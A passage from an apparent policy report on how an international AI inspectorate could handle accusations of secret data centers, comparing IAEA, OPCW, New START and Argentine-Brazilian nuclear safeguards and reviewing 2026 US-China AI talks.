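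That last danger is real, but Berdennikov's remedy would stop most tips, because a government cannot name an informant in an open meeting. Rockwood feared that the wider attack on the agency's powers would bring back the system that had missed Iraq's secret program. She also found Russia's objections surprising, because Russia is a nuclear-armed state and has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. By 2020 the two powers had still not settled their differences over safeguards (Hibbs 2020).

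### The vote on naming users of chemical weapons

A sharper dispute arose at the OPCW in June 2018. Its inspectors could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but not who. A joint investigation with the United Nations had blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others, but Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. Britain then proposed that the OPCW identify the users itself.

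Members approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24, well over the two-thirds required. The other 87 of the 193 member states did not vote either way. Russia, China, Iran, Syria and India were among the opponents. Russia argued that the convention gave the organisation no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame. Russia could have used its veto there to protect its ally Syria, but that does not make its legal argument wrong.

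By early 2024 the new team had blamed Syria's air force for five attacks and the Islamic State group for one. The team's critics cite two former OPCW inspectors who said the organisation had left doubts out of its 2019 report on the attack in Douma. The OPCW replied that neither man had seen all the evidence. In March 2025 Syria's new government promised to destroy whatever remained of Bashar al-Assad's chemical weapons. The promise supports the charge that Assad had kept part of a program he claimed to have given up, but it does not show who carried out each attack.

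### How well the complaints hold up

The complaint about budgets is accurate but easy to overstate. The IAEA's scale is modeled on the UN's, under which the United States and its allies in Europe and Asia currently pay roughly 60% of the total and China pays about 20%. Funding gives a government influence over what an agency can afford, which is different from influence over what inspectors find.

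The IAEA's staffing record gives the charge more support. Between 1999 and 2024, every head of its safeguards department came from Belgium, Finland or Italy. A leaked American cable from 2009 described Amano, then about to take office, as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", though the diplomats who wrote it may have exaggerated their own success. The agency's leaders have not always sided with the United States, however. Amano's Egyptian predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly contradicted Washington over Iraq.

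The most damaging precedent comes from the UN's inspections in Iraq. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used them to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

Most of the accusations that led to a formal finding were sound. Since 1991 the IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's program after the 1991 war. Romania's new government reported its predecessor's violations. Libya admitted its program in 2003 and gave up the equipment, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In 2025, after Assad's fall, the agency reported uranium particles at a site linked to the bombed Syrian reactor. Iran admitted in 2003 to years of undeclared work, but it complained that later allegations came from Israel (IRNA, 2024). The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear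 Program* reports that 12 states abstained when the board censured Iran in November 2024.

This record covers only charges that reached a vote. The IAEA does not publish how many tips it receives or how many prove false, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the accusers are right.

The complaint about uneven attention has two parts. The first concerns the treaty, which exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from full inspection and which India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The secretariat could not remove that inequality by being fairer. The second concerns how the agency and its members treat friends of the West. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium almost to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not find a breach. A few months later it treated undeclared experiments in Egypt, a member of the movement, almost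 as mildly, which suggests that cooperation and small quantities mattered in addition to alliances.

The United States has also kept some allies' violations from the board. In 1988 a Taiwanese colonel who had been informing the CIA defected with details of a secret weapons program, and the United States privately pressed Taiwan to shut it down. The pressure ended the program, but because it was private, the list of six leaves out at least one American ally. An American agency that found undeclared chips in an ally's data center might well handle the matter privately too.

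The complaint about secret evidence has the most support. When a government restricts information it supplies, the agency needs that government's permission to show it to the accused. This is why the movement asked members to let the agency share information with Syria.

Defenders of using intelligence reply that ignoring it would reward whoever hides best. A state that has good intelligence but does not expect inspectors to use it may also act alone, leaving them only the remains of a site to examine. For example, the United States briefed the IAEA on the Syrian reactor in April 2008, seven months after Israel had destroyed it.

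### Who wants a say over AI

The same complaints would probably be stronger in AI, because states differ more in their ability to detect violations. Many countries can measure radioactive particles or record an earthquake, but very few could find a hidden data center abroad, so most would have to decide whether to believe the accuser or the accused.

Arguments over the UN's first AI bodies show how much other governments want a part in these judgments. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member independent scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Washington called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

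Neither body could take the place of an inspectorate. The panel summarises research and has no inspectors. Its mandate leaves out military uses, so it would not cover a tip about a data center on a military base. But an inspectorate whose findings were contested might want the panel's scientists to review its methods, since most governments have already approved those scientists.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has presented the organization mainly as a way to share technology and skills with developing countries, not to check compliance. The proposal also wins Beijing support by offering a seat to states that Washington has left out. If most governments came to see an inspectorate as an American project,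 China could cite that opinion when rejecting a finding.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Complaint it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show the accused the evidence | States face secret charges | Accusers may share less |
| Recruit from more regions | Western officials run the inquiry | Few countries have many AI chip specialists |
| Examine the accuser equally | Inspectors watch some states more than others | It may discourage honest accusers |
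| Share data with all members | Most states cannot check a charge | A violator could learn where inspectors look |

Disclosing evidence before a visit risks tipping off the operator, and at that stage the accused needs to know only the site and the alleged breach. After the visit that risk is gone, so the inspectorate could reveal what kind of source the accuser had and any documents the accuser had agreed to release.

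For evidence that must stay secret, the inspectorate could use special advocates, as British courts do. These are lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for a person who is not allowed to see it. Both powers could approve a list of lawyers from other countries in advance, and an accused state could choose its advocate from that list. A known weakness is that advocates generally cannot discuss the secret material with their client once they have seen it, so nobody may notice a simple innocent explanation. Still, the United States would risk much less by showing an intercept to one lawyer than by describing it to the whole board, as Berdennikov wanted.

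Recruitment is slower to change. The UN panel allows no more than two members of any one nationality, and an inspectorate could set a similar limit on its analysts. It could also rotate the post of chief analyst among regions, which would avoid the IAEA's clearest imbalance. Training analysts from countries without an AI industry would take years. Accrediting chip laboratories in India or Brazil would be quicker and would resemble the movement's request to the IAEA.

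The inspectorate could apply equal scrutiny without visiting the accuser's sites. Whenever it ordered satellite images of an accused site, it could also order images of several comparable sites in the accuser's territory, and it could do the same with sales records. The accuser would give up few secrets, so this rule would deter honest tips less than compulsory access would. But it would catch few violations, because the inspectorate would have no tip about where in the accuser's territory to look.

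Sharing data would help states that have no means of detection. The test-ban network already gives every member its raw recordings. An inspectorate could release its images of a site after closing the case, when they would be less useful to a violator. Each year it should also publish how many tips it received, how many led to visits and how many proved true, without naming the accusers. Critics could then check whether intelligence had usually been right, which they cannot do with the IAEA.

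These measures would probably not satisfy a government that was hiding something, but they are more likely to persuade undecided governments, such as the 87 that did not vote at the OPCW, or Switzerland, Argentina and South Africa in 2013. Mayhew reports that after the 2014 consultations even some of the IAEA's more vocal critics received its second report well, although the agency had kept its right to use intelligence.

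## Choosing a two-party or a many-party inspectorate

Governments would accept a verdict more easily if they had a seat in the body that reached it. But each new seat gives another government the chance to read a tip, leak it or vote against a visit. The United States and China could set up a commission of their own, join an agency that many states run, or combine the two, and arms control has an example of each.

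### New START: two parties and no referee

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year without anybody's approval. Between 2011 and March 2020 they carried out 328 inspections. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

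Under New START, a joint commission met in private to discuss complaints, as the ABM Treaty's commission had done. The treaty improved on that earlier arrangement by keeping inspections separate from these disputes, so inspectors would continue to visit bases even when the delegates disagreed.

Inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list, however. If the United States had learned of a secret missile base, it could have photographed the site from space and complained to the commission, but it had no right to send a team. The commission could not settle complaints either. From 2018 Russia publicly complained that it could not confirm the United States had permanently disabled some submarine launch tubes and converted some bombers to conventional weapons. The delegates never resolved the matter, and no third party could rule on it.

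Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the 15-year treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying that Western restrictions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Russia then called off a commission meeting planned for November, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The United States responded by withholding most of its own data.

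Reciprocity explains both why the inspections worked for years and why they collapsed. Each side let inspectors in because it wanted to send its own, so once one stopped, the other had little reason to continue. The war in Ukraine did far more damage to the inspections than any dispute about warheads. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly damage a US–China inspectorate, however well its inspectors worked.

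### The IAEA board: many parties and a vote

At the IAEA, any member state can pass on a tip. The secretariat decides whether to follow it up, and a board of 35 governments votes on whether the accused has broken its safeguards agreement. Each government has one vote and no veto. Most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting for or against. The agency's statute does not stop an accused state that sits on the board from voting on its own case.

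The board's handling of North Korea shows that this arrangement can act on a rival's evidence and still fail to get an inspection. In 1992 the agency's own samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 American officials showed the board satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, and the board backed the director general's request to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the nuclear treaty. On April 1 the board declared North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, and their 1994 deal postponed the inspection, which never took place.

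The board could not get inspectors into the sites, but it reached a finding less than two months after it saw the photographs, even though the accused state and a great power both opposed it. China did not support any of the four findings in this table, but the board adopted them all.

| Finding of a breach | For | Against | Abstained | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | Against |
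| Iran, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | Against |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |

The finding against Syria passed with the support of fewer than half the members. Of the four findings, only the one against North Korea would have passed if the rule had required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes. A consensus rule would have blocked all four.

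Beijing would probably read this table as a reason to insist on a veto in any AI agency. Washington might want one too, since it could not count on a majority in a larger body. An agency with both vetoes would have many members but would deadlock like a two-party commission.

A vote can also end inspectors' access. Israel attacked Iran the day after the board's 2025 finding, although it had prepared the attack long before. Within weeks Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

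### Argentina and Brazil: a joint agency with a second one beside it

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium-enrichment plants in secret while they were rivals. In the 1980s they began to reassure each other, and their presidents toured each other's plants. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that neither diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate, ABACC, has a governing commission with two members from each country, so neither can outvote the other. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994, the IAEA also inspects these plants. The two agencies share some instruments and plan visits together, but each has to reach its own conclusions. If ABACC's commission split evenly over an accusation, the IAEA could still inspect and report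 to its board.

The IAEA has sometimes wanted more access than the host country would give. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect the design, and the IAEA objected that its inspectors could not see enough. After months of talks, Brazil let them see more of the pipes and connections but not the centrifuges. An AI inspectorate could expect similar bargaining over how much it may see of a training cluster's layout.

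ABACC is weaker evidence about accusations. Neither Argentina nor Brazil is publicly known to have used it to accuse the other of cheating, and both had returned to civilian rule and begun cooperating before they created it. Its record shows that former rivals can inspect each other every year for three decades, at least when both already want to prove their innocence.

### One tip under three sets of rules

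The table applies the three sets of rules to the same event, a charge by one member that another has a secret site.

| Question | Two-party (New START) | Many-party (IAEA) | Mixed (ABACC and the IAEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may submit a tip? | The two powers | Any member state | Either partner to the joint agency, and any member state to the IAEA |
| Who sees it? | Both delegations | The secretariat, and board members if the case reaches them | The agency that receives it, unless it passes the tip on |
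| Who orders a visit? | Either power, but only at listed sites | The secretariat asks and the board can insist, but the accused can refuse | Either agency, within its own rules |
| What happens in deadlock? | Nobody rules, and either side can walk away | The board votes, but enforcement may stop at a Security Council veto | The IAEA can still report |
| Where do other states stand? | They have no seat | They have one vote each while on the board | They have a say only through the IAEA |

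None of the three sets of rules would have got inspectors into the paper mill against China's will. New START gave no right to visit unlisted places, and the IAEA depends on the host to let inspectors in. An AI agreement would have to add that right, whether it had two parties or many. The simplest way is to give each power a fixed number of visits a year to undeclared buildings and let no commission or board block them.

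### Where the AI proposals fit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have many member countries, but its council would begin with only the United States and China. They think an agreement can adapt faster when few governments have to approve a change. They also argue that an agreement between only those two countries would not last long, since developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. They would therefore recruit as many countries as possible by offering security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where those offers failed.

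A country such as Malaysia might then supply tips without a vote on what followed. The council could later admit states with power or with leverage over AI development, and the Netherlands would be an obvious candidate. But because the draft requires consensus before an inspection, every new member could block one.

The next table shows how quickly this becomes a problem. It assumes, for illustration, that each government independently has a 10% chance of blocking a justified visit and a 2% chance of leaking a tip. It leaves out the accused government, which would nearly always object.

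| Governments involved | Chance that all agree to a visit | Chance that at least one leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 4% |
| 5 | 59% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 18% |
| 35 | 3% | 51% |

The two columns need not describe the same group of governments. A treaty could have 100 members but let only five see a tip and require nobody's consent for a visit. Much of the case against a large agency is an objection to letting every member read everything and block anything.

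Daley describes a two-party joint secretariat. To reduce the damage from deadlock, he would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on escalating consequences, which might include stricter inspections or the loss of market access. A divided secretariat would then have less to decide, although its members could still disagree about the facts. Daley also suggests that a panel with security clearance, or one that both sides trust, could assess sensitive technical questions and publish its conclusions without its methods. He warns that the panel would be useless if the parties distrusted its members or its handling of their secrets.

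Harack and colleagues propose a jointly verified data center that would process other sites' records without exposing those sites' secrets. It could serve all three forms. One option they consider is putting it in a neutral location, which would presumably make a third country the host.

If the charge is about what a declared site has been computing, such a data center could do part of a referee's work. The two governments would argue about the test before they knew the result, and neither would have to trust the other's analysts to interpret that result. The data center would not help with the paper mill, because the mill's owner would not be sending it any records.

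Harack and colleagues also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large systems across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. If some of those sites were in third countries, a strictly two-party body could check only part of a training run.

### What a referee is for

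One argument for a two-party body is that most AI chips appear to be in the United States and China. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of was in the United States and about 15% was in China. These shares are rough because the sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. If these shares held for all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, other countries would have about two million, enough for 200 secret sites of 10,000 each.

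In a two-party inspectorate, the United States and China can also exchange comparable access. Each has large data centers to open and secrets to protect, so if one refuses an inspection, the other can refuse in return. Most members of a large agency would have nothing comparable to open. They would vote on how much risk the two powers should accept while accepting almost none themselves.

A neutral judge is much more useful when the response to a breach depends on other countries. Under the reference agreement, discovering a breach warns the other side, which then chooses its own response. If American inspectors had counted 30,000 undeclared chips, Washington would not need a third country such as Brazil to confirm the number. But if the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing machines in China because of an American accusation, it would risk Chinese retaliation, so it would want an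 independent finding first. Countries that Beijing asked to act against the United States would want the same.

A judge might also discourage a government from leaving the agreement on a pretext, because an alleged breach is easier to use as an excuse when the only other opinion comes from the accused. But a government that has decided to leave can ignore a panel as easily as Russia ignored the New START commission.

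A mixed body looks best for handling tips. American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's declared data centers, as Argentine and Brazilian inspectors check each other's nuclear plants. A team from third states could make the visits prompted by tips, since the accuser's own inspectors would gain the most from a false charge. Each power could order a few of these visits a year without a vote. The third-state members would write the finding, which the two powers could dispute but not suppress. TSMC, ASML and the memory-chip makers could supply records under contract, so their governments would not need voting seats.

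Choosing the third states would be the hardest part. The countries with the most chip expertise are American allies, which Beijing would not accept, and Washington would not accept some of China's closest partners. Before the first accusation, each government could strike names from a long list of individual experts, which would probably leave people from countries such as Brazil, India, Singapore and Switzerland. Few would have run a large AI cluster, so they would need training at declared sites. If either power refused outsiders, a two-party body with automatic visits would still be better than a large agency in which either power could block visits.

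### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments' 2026 talks are still far from any of these forms, and nothing they have announced provides for inspections. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that during Trump's visit to China in May, the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI. The last official AI dialogue was two years earlier.

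According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue during trade talks from September 20 to 23 and held a first session there. The ministry said the next session would take place before the end of November. American officials seem not to have counted the September session, since Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the inaugural ones.

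On September 26, the US and Chinese governments confirmed that they would also open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz notes that the White House did not say which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Two days before the announcement, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

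Bessent gave more detail on the plans in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced systems before release. He said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

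Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. By November 28 neither government had explained how the military commitment would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in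 December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Exchanging testing practices resembles what Harack and colleagues call transferring knowledge, which they think states could verify today, within political limits. They judge that detecting and responding to AI emergencies is unverifiable now and only possibly verifiable after five years of serious effort. The incident channel could operate without verification, but the receiver of an alert would have no agreed way to check it.

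The arrangement also depends on trade relations. Bessent and He lead the dialogue because they lead the tariff talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

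### How Chinese officials and scholars see the talks

China officially favors both two-party and many-party approaches. On September 28 a foreign journalist asked whether the new dialogue was closer to Washington's narrow approach than to the broad multilateral one that China had long supported. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk with the United States directly, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* He did not say which body should handle an accusation.

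The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, opened in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned that measures taken for safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A many-party inspectorate would have to win over governments like Pakistan's, which might ask for access to chips in return for their votes.

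Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, argues that the main unsettled question is who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. According to the article, Beijing insists on reciprocity because it does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. The same dispute would arise over who decides that a tip is serious enough to justify a visit.

The article also recounts an incident CNN reported on September 18. According to CNN's four sources, an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to intercept it when a senior analyst saw that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. The Huxiu author thinks the incident led to the new channel, but he infers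 this from the dates alone. If the story is accurate, the accuser was sincere, nearly acted, and had no quick way to ask the accused for an explanation.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, offers a more developed Chinese proposal in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and later turning them into a more formal crisis channel. She also proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, sometimes with experts in third countries, to compare testing methods, incident reports and release practices. She criticises Washington for asking for cooperation while adding restrictions, and Beijing for not yet publishing a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape most of the discussion.

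Xiao advised both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The meeting still went ahead, so the two governments can apparently keep talking despite a dispute of that size.

Xiao's working group could do some of the preparation for inspections, though she does not propose them. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. It spent two decades testing seismic methods that negotiators later built into the nuclear test-ban treaty. He thinks two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises. In a first round, American and Chinese specialists might estimate the size of the same few data centers from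 the same satellite images, then compare both sets of estimates with the owners' records.
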